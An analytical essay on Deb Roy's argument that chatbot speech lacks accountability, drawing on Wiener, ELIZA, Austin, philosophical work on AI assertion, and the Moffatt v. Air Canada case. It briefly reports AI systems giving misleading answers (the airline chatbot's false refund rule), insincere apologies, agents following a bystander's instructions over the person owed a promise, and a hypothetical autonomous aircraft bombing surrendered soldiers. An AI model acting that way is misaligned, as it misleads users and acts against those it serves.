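# Deb Roy's "Words Without Consequence": language models and accountability for speech

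## The essay, its author and the history it draws on

*Words Without Consequence* is an essay by Deb Roy, who directs the Center for Constructive Communication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Atlantic published it on 15 February 2026. Roy argues that chatbots now apologize, advise and promise as fluently as people do, although no one behind the words could suffer for them, and that living with such speech lowers what people expect when they talk to one another. In one of Roy's examples, a chatbot makes a mistake, apologizes when the user corrects it, then errs and apologizes again just as smoothly. People would trust a colleague's third apology less than the first, but the chatbot has no standing to lose, so it can keep apologizing indefinitely.

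Such chatbots run on large language models (LLMs); ChatGPT is one example. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text until it can produce language itself, essentially by predicting what comes next. An apology is a speech act, which is something a person does by saying something, as with promising, asserting or advising. The idea goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin. An apology does more than convey information, because it is supposed to change how things stand between two people. Roy complains that LLMs produce the wording of such acts in bulk without what gives them weight. MIT News, in its notice of the essay, highlighted the sentence in which he identifies what is missing. Social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by what it says, and an LLM provides no such agent.

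That claim is about machines, and argument alone might largely settle it. Roy also claims that chatbots are training their users "to accept words without ownership and meaning without accountability", and that once this becomes normal it "changes what it means to be human". These claims are about people and are much harder to establish by argument alone.

### From talking robots to civic dialogue

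Roy came to the subject as an engineer. According to the MIT Alumni Association, he grew up building robots in a basement in Canada, studied computer engineering at the University of Waterloo, earned a doctorate at MIT in 1999 and joined its faculty the following year. His dissertation was about machine-learning models of how people learn language, and in it and his later work he asked how words come to mean anything.

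A program that knows only how words relate to one another is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. The solution is usually called language grounding, which means linking words to perception and action so that a machine's words refer to things in the world. In doctoral work, Roy gave a computer recordings of caregivers talking to infants, without transcripts, and camera images of the toys they were playing with. The program looked for stretches of sound and visual shapes that often occurred together, and treated the strongest pairings as words. Roy's group later built robots that could also act, so that a word such as "heavy" could be linked to what happens when an arm lifts something. The MIT Media Lab's list of publications from those years includes work on searching video by spatial descriptions and on steering a small aircraft with ordinary language.

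In the best-known project, Roy recorded some 240,000 hours of audio and video of his infant son learning to talk. His TED talk about it, *Birth of a Word*, has had more than three million views online. (The boy was born in 2005, six years after Roy finished his doctorate, so the alumni association is wrong to tie these recordings to his dissertation.) Researchers used the recordings to study why a child says one word months before another. In *Predicting the Birth of a Spoken Word*, Brandon Roy and colleagues (2015) found that the child tended to produce a word earlier if the adults had used it in distinctive circumstances, such as in one room or at one time of day. How often the adults used it mattered less. This fits the grounding view, since it suggests that children learn words partly through the situations in which they hear them.

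Roy then took his interest in matching talk to events into the media business. According to *Deb Roy*, the MIT Media Lab's profile of its former executive director, he co-founded Bluefin Labs to analyze how television and social media interact. Twitter bought the company in 2013 and made him its chief media scientist until 2017. In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Roy and Sinan Aral published *The Spread of True and False News Online* in Science. They traced about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false and that some three million people had shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories travelled faster and further, and users were about 70 percent more likely to retweet them. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at much the same rate, so the difference came from people, perhaps because false stories were more novel and stirred stronger feelings.

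Every speaker in that medium was, at least nominally, a person with a future and a reputation, yet the ordinary penalties for saying false things worked poorly. Accountability for speech was therefore already weak before the chatbots discussed in the 2026 essay, whatever effect they are now having on it.

Roy responded at the time by moving away from social media and toward organized conversation. The Tech (2024), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the work on false news sparked his interest in building new tools for communication. His center studies what it calls "ancient wisdoms", such as facilitated dialogue and deep listening, alongside digital technology. It works closely with Cortico, a nonprofit that Roy co-founded and leads as its unpaid chief executive. Cortico runs a platform for recording small-group conversations and finding themes across them. When Roy writes that public language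 needs real people behind it, he is also describing what he has spent years building. This helps explain where he looks for remedies, though it doesn't count against his argument.

In *Q&A*, an interview published by MIT News in October, Dizikes (2026) asked Roy when he first noticed the lack of accountability behind AI-generated words. Roy answered that it came into focus when ChatGPT launched. He joked that his doctoral work had dealt in "Puny Language Models", and said that ChatGPT changed both the depth of the model and its knowledge and the way a person could interact with it. He became "obsessed" with finding its limits and could not find them. This was awkward for him because he had built his case for tenure on the view that understanding what words mean takes a physical body and life experience, not just the processing of words and other symbols. ChatGPT had been trained on text and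 had neither. He returned to the philosophy of AI, which he had once studied deeply, to ask again what separates such a system from a person.

In the essay, Roy argues that the grounding work left out the speaker's stake in what is said, rather than simply insisting that the machine does not really understand. Grounding connects a word to the world, but an apology or a promise also connects it to the speaker. A robot that has learned "heavy" by lifting things can wrongly tell someone that a box is light, and the person may hurt their back, but the robot faces no consequences. This makes the new argument stronger than the old one, because it does not depend on chatbots being bad at anything, and engineers cannot undermine it simply by giving a model a body.

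### Wiener's two warnings

The first of the essay's two histories is about Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the general study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roy draws from Wiener the warnings that a machine's capability tends to displace its users' responsibility and that efficiency wears away human dignity.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book on cybernetics for general readers, reaches the first warning through a discussion of chess. A computer that looks two moves ahead and scores the resulting positions can play a passable game. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that such a machine might be a first step toward one that judges military situations. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewing an earlier book of Wiener's in Le Monde, had imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would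 help run a state. Wiener thought Dubarle's machine was far too crude to seize power. He worried instead that people would use such machines to control others, and that the public would accept a machine's decisions without asking what principles lay behind them.

Wiener illustrates the point with two old stories. In *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it from a company as consolation after his son dies in its factory. Wiener likens a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the paw, because it grants exactly what someone asked for, while one that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle, which is under no obligation to decide as its owner would have done. He concludes that anyone who shifts responsibility onto either kind of machine has thrown it to the winds and will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". The passage is near the end of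 the tenth chapter in the revised edition of 1954, and its wording differs slightly from Roy's quotation.

In the second warning, which follows directly, Wiener writes that when an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that the raw material is flesh and blood. He counts armies, corporations and large laboratories among these machines. In the first edition he had called the whole book a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings", a line that Steve Heims quotes in the introduction to a 1989 reprint. Efficiency is more Roy's word here than Wiener's. Wiener objects to treating people as parts, and would presumably object just as much if the arrangement were wasteful.

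Wiener was writing about decisions and Roy is writing about speech, so Wiener's point may not fully carry over to chatbots. Their images also suggest different conclusions. In Wiener's, people try to get rid of responsibility and it comes back to them, greater than before. Roy writes that when an LLM speaks, the human stakes of speech "have nowhere to attach". If Wiener is right, they attach to the people who built the system, put it to work or relied on it, even if nobody has held those people responsible. Wiener therefore gives better support to the claim that machines tempt people to let go of responsibility than to the claim that the responsibility is then gone.

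Roy is also wrong to say that Wiener helped design antiaircraft missiles that killed people. Wiener's wartime project was a device for aiming guns, and it seems to have killed no one. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison explains that a shell could take 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gunner had to fire at where the plane was going to be. Wiener's predictor tracked the plane by radar and used statistics on that particular pilot's past movements to predict its path. Visiting officials found the predictions uncanny, but the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and Galison says it had no practical consequences. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman write in Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* that the device, which he made with the engineer Julian Bigelow, never saw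 combat.

Roy could fairly have made the looser statement that Wiener's work served a war in which people died. Wiener's report on the underlying mathematics reached Washington in 1942, and the editor of The Atlantic wrote in 1947 that his ideas had played a significant part in theories "essential in winning the war". A biographical note in the 1989 reprint also credits him with improving "Navy projectiles", but doesn't specify the improvement.

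The missiles in Roy's essay may come from a letter by Wiener, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), which The Atlantic printed 79 years before the essay. In it, Wiener refused to send a paper he had written during the war to a researcher who was working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company. The letter does not say that the paper was about missiles, though Strand makes the easy mistake of describing it that way in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*. The letter would have served Roy better than the missiles do, because it is a very clear example of a person standing behind his words. Wiener wrote that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act" and that he had to take serious responsibility for whom he gave it to. He admitted that the man could get the paper elsewhere and that the refusal was a formality, but he still refused publicly and under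 his own name.

Wiener's view of intention fits less easily with the essay. Galison recounts how the predictor led Wiener to think that intention is nothing more than a certain kind of self-correcting behavior, so that a sailor who says the torpedo behind the boat is "trying to get me" is speaking sensibly. On that view, it is hard to see why a chatbot that changes course after a correction is any less purposeful than a person who does. Roy probably doesn't need to answer this, because his test for a speaker is whether things can go worse for it because of what it said, and a torpedo fails that test however purposeful it may be.

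### Weizenbaum, ELIZA and the secretary

The second, shorter history concerns Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who in 1966 described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords, broke the sentence up around the most important one, and put the pieces into a ready-made reply, making changes such as "my" to "your". Someone who complained about their mother might be asked to say more about their family. If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Its most famous version imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant of the world.

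Weizenbaum told the story of the secretary ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). She had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was. One day she began typing to it, and after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording sessions so that he could study them, others accused him of wanting to spy on people's intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists believed that such programs could develop into automated treatment. Weizenbaum wrote that he had not realized that brief contact with such a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a program with understanding because it converses is now called the ELIZA effect.

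"Delusional" seems too strong a word for the secretary. A person may want privacy while writing a diary without believing that the diary understands, and few people would want their boss to watch them type about their feelings. The story is also a single anecdote, from a book in which Weizenbaum argued that computers should not be given certain tasks even if they can do them. If he remembered it correctly, the secretary treated the exchange as confidential even though she knew ELIZA was a program. This matters for Roy's argument because most people who use chatbots today know they are talking to a machine, so reminding them may not change much.

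ELIZA, though, only gave people's own sentences back to them, so any wisdom they found in its replies was their own. An LLM can recommend a drug dose or advise someone to get divorced, and the person who acts on that advice lives with the result even if they never believed the machine understood.

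## The argument that no one answers for a chatbot's words

Roy's essay moves back and forth between what chatbots are and what they do to the people who use them. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. Meaningful speech needs both linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language well, and accountability, which means being open to blame, penalty or loss for what one has said.
2. Only a continuous agent with something to lose can be accountable.
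3. An LLM is not such an agent. Its owner can copy it or delete it, and it has no body, social standing or reputation at stake.
4. Listeners still expect responsibility from whatever speaks to them fluently.
5. Repeated exposure to fluent speech with no one behind it weakens that expectation, including between people.

The last two steps could be false even if the first three are true.

Roy grants that LLMs have real linguistic competence. He rejects the dismissal of them as "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues made famous in 2021 for systems that string words together by statistics without meaning anything. Some philosophers still hold that LLM outputs mean nothing. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, for example, defends this view while accepting that the models write fluent and informative text. Roy's argument is stronger without this view, because people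 could easily ignore a chatbot that talked nonsense.

Roy also holds that neither accuracy nor alignment (getting a system to do what people want of it) would solve the problem, since a chatbot that never made a mistake would still have no stake in its answers. But people rely on thermometers and railway timetables even though neither faces consequences for an error. If a chatbot were as reliable about drug doses as a good thermometer is about temperature, its lack of a stake would matter much less. Yet no amount of accuracy would turn its output into an apology. The first step therefore seems too strong as a claim about all meaningful speech, but more plausible for speech that is supposed to commit the speaker.

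The second step also needs some care. A dying person has little future left to make worse but can still apologize, and the family may take that apology more seriously than any before it. Roy could reply that the dying still care how others will remember them, but then caring about something matters more than continuity. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) instead bases accountability on a standing that people confer on one another as they keep track of who has committed to what. It agrees with Roy that accountability cannot pass to machines. But if people confer the standing, it is less clear why being open to copying and deletion should rule out accountability. People hold companies to their word even though companies have no bodies and feel no shame.

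Roy thinks human dignity is at risk. By dignity he seems to mean the standing people have when they can commit themselves by speaking and others take them seriously enough to hold them to it. This is narrower than the usual philosophical sense, a worth that every person has whatever they do. Babies and people with advanced dementia cannot answer for what they say, and they have no less dignity for that. Roy's point makes more sense as one about how capable adults treat one another. Asking a friend to explain a broken promise is a form of respect because it treats the friend as someone whose word counts. If people got used to shrugging off empty promises, they would show one another less of this respect, even if no single broken promise did much harm.

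### Abuses and misfires

Roy takes his terms for what goes wrong in a chatbot's apology from J. L. Austin. In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) pointed out that some sentences perform an act instead of describing something. A person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, if someone accepts it. Such a sentence can't be false, but it can go wrong, and Austin lists six conditions it must meet to succeed. There must be an accepted procedure, and the people and circumstances must be suitable for it. Everyone involved must carry it out correctly and completely. They must also have the thoughts, feelings or intentions it calls for, and act accordingly afterwards.

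If any of the first four conditions fails, the result is a misfire, and the act never takes place. Austin imagines someone who walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle against it and names it the *Mr. Stalin*, although nobody chose them to do so. This does not give the ship a name. If one of the last two conditions fails, the result is an abuse, in which the act takes place but is hollow. Someone who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping the promise has still promised.

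Roy classes chatbot apologies and promises as abuses. The classification is attractive because the words have the right form but the feeling or intention is missing. But Austin's reason for treating an insincere promise as a promise counts against it. He mentions Hippolytus, who protests in Greek tragedy that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. If promising were an inner act, every cheat would have this excuse. Austin prefers the saying that "our word is our bond". An insincere promise is an abuse rather than a misfire because it still binds the person who makes it.

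It is hard to find anyone bound by a chatbot's promise. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong time for a film and promises to be more careful in future. On Roy's account, there is no continuous agent to carry the obligation forward, and the company that runs the chatbot may not know that the conversation took place. The promise then looks like what Austin calls a misfire, because one of the parties is unsuitable. Austin separates cases in which someone merely lacks the authority from cases in which something of the wrong kind is involved, such as appointing a horse as consul. If Roy's third step is right, a chatbot's promise is closer to the second kind of case.

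Austin warns that his categories overlap and that the choice between them is sometimes arbitrary, but here the choice makes a practical difference. The victim of an insincere promise can complain that the other party broke it. After a misfire there was no promise to break, so any complaint has to be against whoever led the user to think there was one. Roy can accept this and keep most of his argument, because enough fake promises could still make people suspicious of real ones, as counterfeit banknotes do with real notes. But he has to give up the idea that the chatbot itself has acted in bad faith.

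Experiments with AI agents, which are LLMs that use software tools to carry out tasks, show more concretely how a machine's promise can go wrong. *Empty Commitments* (2026) looks at agents that promise things their setup doesn't let them do. On the account of John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, such a promise is defective because the speaker cannot perform the act. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests whether agents follow the rule that normally only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it. In simulated workplace chats, smaller models went on keeping promises after that person had released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped promises on anyone's direct word. Nearly all of them took a promise up again when a bystander told them to.

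None of the models reliably treated a promise as owed to a particular person. But when they were given the rule about who may release them from a promise, they obeyed the wrong people much less often, and an agent could keep its own record of which promises were still in force. The workplace was artificial and its messages scripted, so real offices may be harder, but engineers can probably build agents that keep their promises properly. Much of the point of a promise is that the thing gets done, and someone whose agent always did what it promised might not care much whether the promise had really bound it. Alignment therefore seems able to solve more of the problem for promises than Roy allows.

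It would help much less with apologies. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) starts from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology. Some, such as having the standing to accept blame, resemble Austin's first group of conditions, and others, such as feeling sorrow and committing to reform, resemble his second. A person who fakes the sorrow may still have the standing, but a chatbot has neither. In one of the paper's examples, a user opened a chat with Microsoft Copilot by saying that a wrong answer the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, though it could not tell what the question had been, let alone whether its answer had been wrong.

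Magnus and colleagues conclude that chatbots can produce at most a rote apology, like a bank's recorded message apologizing to callers for the delay. This comparison may slightly overrate the chatbot's apology, because the recorded apology, though worth little, is at least the bank's, whereas nobody at Microsoft was apologizing for the $130.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Most of what chatbots produce is ordinary information rather than promises or apologies. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a chatbot asserts nothing even when it gives the capital of Chad. They set two requirements for being able to assert. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. A model trained further to make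 its answers correct, or faithful to its sources, may pass the first but fails the second.

The sanction at issue here is milder than a fine or a jail sentence. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three conditions for it: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first, since people notice which ones are unreliable. Some may meet the second, because developers use human ratings to adjust them. Butlin and Viebahn think they all fail the third. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism, but the criticism isn't bad for it, and nobody would say that it asserts the temperature. They suggest that a machine would probably have to be conscious or care about something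 for anything to be bad for it.

This is very close to Roy's test for a speaker, though Butlin and Viebahn published theirs six months before his essay and applied it more narrowly. If they are right, a chatbot's statements misfire along with its promises, and the first half of Roy's argument applies to nearly everything it produces. But ordinary talk about chatbots would then be wrong. Someone who says "ChatGPT told me the shop was open" would be mistaken in thinking that ChatGPT had told them anything, even if the shop was open.

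Williams and Bayne find that hard to accept. When challenged, chatbots will often defend a statement, give reasons for it, and withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong, which is much of what listeners expect from a person who asserts something. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with toddlers. A two-year-old who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day has done something like asserting, though it is doubtful that the child understands the rules of assertion or is harmed much by losing credibility. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too, though they acknowledge that the two cases differ in many ways.

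If assertion comes in degrees, accountability presumably does too, and Roy's claim that chatbots have none becomes a claim that they have less. That is still a serious complaint about something that gives medical advice. The comparison with children also helps Roy in one respect, because parents who correct a toddler are raising someone who will later be accountable for what they say. A user who corrects a chatbot may get a better answer but isn't preparing it for that responsibility.

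Another approach is to attribute a chatbot's words to a person behind it. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that artificial speech is like that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. The girl says the words, but the father is making the request. On this view, a chatbot's promise binds whoever it speaks for. This works well for a shop that uses a chatbot to take orders, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot because, as Williams and Bayne object, it is often unclear whom the chatbot would be speaking for. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT whether to leave a marriage and it says yes, OpenAI has not advised that user to divorce.

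Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, takes this further and comes closest of these philosophers to Roy. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Löhr argues that conversation creates its own kind of gap, because a speaker owes it to a particular listener to make true statements and keep promises. He imagines an advanced version of Amazon's assistant, Alexa, that keeps learning from its owner. If it fails to turn the oven on at six, Amazon can reply that the device is not defective and still has to learn. Amazon would owe a refund for a defective product, but the company itself never promised that the oven would be on. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots or admit that chatbots don't really speak. He prefers the first option, which Roy's third step rules out.

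Amazon's excuse may be weaker than Löhr supposes. A company that sells a device knowing it will sometimes ruin dinner has chosen to take that risk. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German court has already refused to treat a medical practice's chatbot as a third party. But compensating someone for a ruined dinner is different from having promised the dinner, so Löhr's argument still holds as a point about what the company's money cannot replace.

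Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes a more relaxed view and treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. Users treat it as a character who can assert things, much as theatre audiences treat an actor's vows as vows. (Austin had set such speech aside as hollow or void in a peculiar way.) Magnus and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that this could work for statements. People can use Orion's belt to find a patch of sky without believing in Orion, and they can similarly use a chatbot's "statements" to learn about the world. But pretending that the chatbot is sorry teaches them only about the pretense. If Mallory is right, Roy's fifth step becomes harder to defend, since watching plays doesn't usually make people trust their friends less. Roy would need to show that chatbot users forget they are pretending, or that pretending all day at work has effects that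 a night at the theatre does not.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Roy draws a parallel with autonomous weapons to show that a missing speaker matters morally. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no human pilot.

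The programmers may have warned the army about the risk. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns and chooses for itself will sometimes do things they could not have predicted, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the machine out, as an officer does when firing artillery. But the more the machine picks its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice. The army could instead punish the machine by docking its wages or destroying it, but Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that would mean something to a victim's grieving family. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

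Roy's summary omits an important limit on this argument. Sparrow finds a responsibility gap only for machines that, like child soldiers, are too independent for their commanders to fully control but cannot answer for themselves. Whoever deploys a less independent machine remains responsible for the damage it does. Sparrow includes the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote, such as cruise missiles, in this second group because they are like other long-range weapons that can go astray.

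A chatbot's place on this scale is unclear. Roy says it is not a continuous agent, which suggests a place near the bottom, where Sparrow would hold the people who deployed it responsible. The parallel works better if chatbots are more independent than the rest of the essay implies. That may be true of agents that work for hours without supervision, but it is less plausible for a chatbot answering a question about cough medicine.

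Other philosophers deny that even very capable weapons create a responsibility gap. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command settles who is responsible, since it already divides responsibility among its members. A chatbot company has a similar structure. Some staff choose the training data, others decide what the chatbot may say about medicine, and someone approves its release. Each could share the blame for a dangerous answer, even if none of them foresaw it.

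This reply seems good when the question is who should pay or resign. It does less for someone who wanted an apology, because dividing the blame among forty managers doesn't make any of them sorry. Roy's parallel with weapons therefore suits his purpose less well than it first appears. Sparrow wanted someone to punish, and chatbot companies can usually provide one. Roy's concern is that the chatbot itself is not a party to the conversation.

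### Whether this is new

Roy's claim that speech has been separated from consequence for the first time has some obvious counterexamples. Politicians read speeches that other people wrote. Companies send the same letter of regret to thousands of customers. University committees draft statements expressing sorrow, even though perhaps nobody involved feels it.

In most of these cases, someone still answers for the words. A president who reads a ghostwritten promise has made that promise, and voters won't accept the excuse that a speechwriter chose the words. A bad statement can damage a university's future by driving away students and donors. These cases show that one person can compose the words while another answers for them, but Roy is worried about a different separation. The form letter is closer to a chatbot's output. If no one has read the customer's complaint, "we take your concerns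 very seriously" is about as empty as anything a chatbot produces, though the letter still carries the company's name.

The essay answers that no earlier medium conversed, personalized and seemed to understand all at once. A form letter cannot reply, and a ghostwriter cannot write separately to millions of people at once. ELIZA is a partial exception, since it did converse. The claim is reasonable if it means that the combination is new. It supports the fourth step of the argument, because people are more likely to expect responsibility from something that seems to have listened to them. It does not support the third step, because a chatbot would have no greater stake in its words if it wrote like a form letter.

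The older cases also bear on the fifth step. Callers have heard recorded apologies for decades, and there is little sign that they now think less of an apology from a friend. They seem to have learned to discount only the recordings, and they might learn to do the same with chatbots. But callers can easily keep a bank's recording separate from a friend because the two sound nothing alike. A chatbot that remembers the caller's name and what went wrong last time sounds much more like a friend.

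## Roy's remedies and the question of who can be held liable

Roy proposes limits on the use of AI in settings such as schools and workplaces, rather than leaving listeners to learn which apologies to discount. He also calls for preserving authorship, traceability and clear liability, so that people can find out who takes responsibility for a text, where it came from, and who is liable if it does harm. He rejects both giving up the tools altogether and relying on more capable models to solve the problem.

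Roy doesn't specify which uses a school should limit, who would enforce the limits, or how to divide liability when one company builds a model and another deploys it. His argument does suggest limiting AI where the words commit someone to something. A teacher's written judgment of a pupil's essay does this, because the pupil can ask why the mark was low and the teacher ought to have a reason. A manager's appraisal of an employee is similar, but a spelling checker commits nobody to anything. Schools and employers that limited AI only in cases like the first two would keep most of its usefulness, whereas a blanket limit would be hard to justify on Roy's premises.

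### The avatar state

Roy also opposes what he calls an avatar state, a political system in which artificial representatives debate and decide for citizens. Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) had described the idea a year earlier in *Conversation Networks*, a piece on digital tools for public discussion. They imagined an AI avatar for every citizen that would continuously take part in community debate on that person's behalf. They cited research in which AI simulations based on interviews with individual people accurately predicted those people's attitudes and behavior, and they worried that such a system could hand power to whoever controlled the AI.

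Avatars have some merit, since they could at least represent people who are too busy to attend consultations, such as someone with two jobs. The American writer Walter Lippmann doubted that most people have the expertise, time or interest to take part in government. Overney (2025) notes in *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication*, a paper from Roy's center, that traditional consultations mostly attract a privileged minority.

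Roy therefore needs an objection that would hold even if the avatars were accurate and nobody abused them. One comes from Roy and colleagues, who describe working through disagreement as an integral part of deliberation. People whose avatars do this for them miss that process and may be no more willing to live with the result. Another comes from the argument about promises. If two avatars strike a compromise over a new block of flats, neither neighbor has agreed to anything. Elected representatives also make bargains that their voters never see, but they have to defend those bargains and can lose their seats. A city could restore some of the missing consent by asking citizens to approve whatever their avatars had agreed, though people who had no time for the meeting may not read the agreement either.

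### Answering for a public comment

Roy took the remedy further in "Who stands behind the words?", an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His central demand, according to Dizikes, is that someone should be answerable for every piece of text in public life, whoever or whatever wrote it. A person is answerable for a statement if others can ask them to explain, defend or correct it.

The leading example is the comment period, in which officials invite the public's views on a planned policy. Officials have long received mass-produced fake comments and have mostly learned to spot them, but AI can make each fake read as though a different person wrote it.

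The older fakes were already a serious problem. The US Federal Communications Commission once asked for public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to The Star's *Safeguarding democracy from AI* (2024), New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fabricated, under invented names or those of real people who had not consented. The broadband industry, which wanted fewer rules, had generated a large portion of the fakes.

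Counterpoint, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes a more recent case involving AI. The board of a Southern California agency rejected a proposal by seven votes to five after receiving tens of thousands of emails opposing it. An AI-powered advocacy platform had generated more than 20,000 of them. The agency's staff contacted some of the people named as senders, and at least three denied having written. That is a small number, and some of the other named senders may have known about their emails and agreed with them.

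That possibility matters because consent was missing in the proven cases. A retired nurse who tells a chatbot what she thinks of a hospital closure, reads its draft and sends it can explain her view to any official who calls. It makes little difference that she didn't choose the words. Answerability therefore seems a better test than authorship, which Roy asked in February to preserve. Answerability is also fairly easy to check. An agency with 20,000 suspicious emails could estimate how many were genuine by making a few hundred phone calls, provided people picked up. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, recommends giving agencies the authority to disregard submissions that bots have fraudulently sent.

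Answerability can't fully replace accountability, however, because chatbots will explain, defend and correct their statements whenever a user asks. Roy has to insist that the one who answers is a person, and the reason must be that a person has something to lose by answering badly. Answerability describes what people should be able to do about a doubtful statement, but it still depends on his earlier argument about stakes.

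### How Roy's center uses AI

Roy's center and Cortico themselves use AI software to find themes in the discussions they help people hold in schools, civic meetings and private organizations. Dizikes reports that they design the process so that participants can check and override the software's output at each key step, and a person remains responsible for every public comment.

In one project that Roy and colleagues describe, young people in Newark, New Jersey, lead recorded discussions about their community. They also lead the search for themes, using Cortico's platform, and the public can listen to excerpts online. The local youth network uses the material to train teachers and lobby decision-makers. If an official doubts a claim about what the city's young people want, the network can play the recording.

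Roy and colleagues want AI in such projects to refuse any task that calls for a subjective judgment about what other people feel or want. They want it to organize data and point out patterns, and leave interpretation to people. This division is hard to maintain, because deciding that a complaint about late buses and a complaint about rude drivers belong to the same theme is already an interpretation. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues more generally that automated summaries are never neutral, because each one determines what is left out. It argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest it.

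Letting participants override the software probably does more good than the rule about subjective judgments. But people can more easily correct a theme that misdescribes them than notice a remark the software left out.

Officials should also be answerable to the public. Overney reports that people often feel they are sending their views "into a void" because officials never explain what difference those views made. If a city verified every comment but replied to none, only its citizens would be answerable.

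All this works because a group has gathered for a purpose and has time to check a summary. It doesn't extend easily to someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash is dangerous, because nobody else reads the reply and the person asking is unlikely to know enough to correct it. If anyone is to be held accountable for the reply, it will have to be a company.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Companies can be held liable for their chatbots, and the best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no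 applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week.

In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't settle. The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

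Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had claimed $880, but Rivers awarded $650.88 because Moffatt would still have paid taxes and charges on top of the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

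The decision carries little legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and in an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. But its main conclusion seems right. Air Canada used something like the responsibility gap as a defense, and Rivers dismissed it in one paragraph.

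Roy answers the objection that companies can be held liable by saying that responsibility spreads across the developers who build a model, the deployers who offer it to the public and the users who prompt it. Rivers did not face this problem, because he had one airline, one website and a written rule to compare with the chatbot's answer. A case would be harder if a small firm had built a legal-advice app on another company's model and a user had coaxed it into giving bad advice, since each of the three could blame the other two. But a car crash can also involve a driver, a garage and a manufacturer, and courts still divide the damages among them. Roy's reply shows that establishing who is liable may be slow and expensive, but it does not show that nobody is liable.

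Legislators have begun to make it easier to hold someone liable. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a defense close to Air Canada's. Defendants can still argue that others, including other companies, share the fault.

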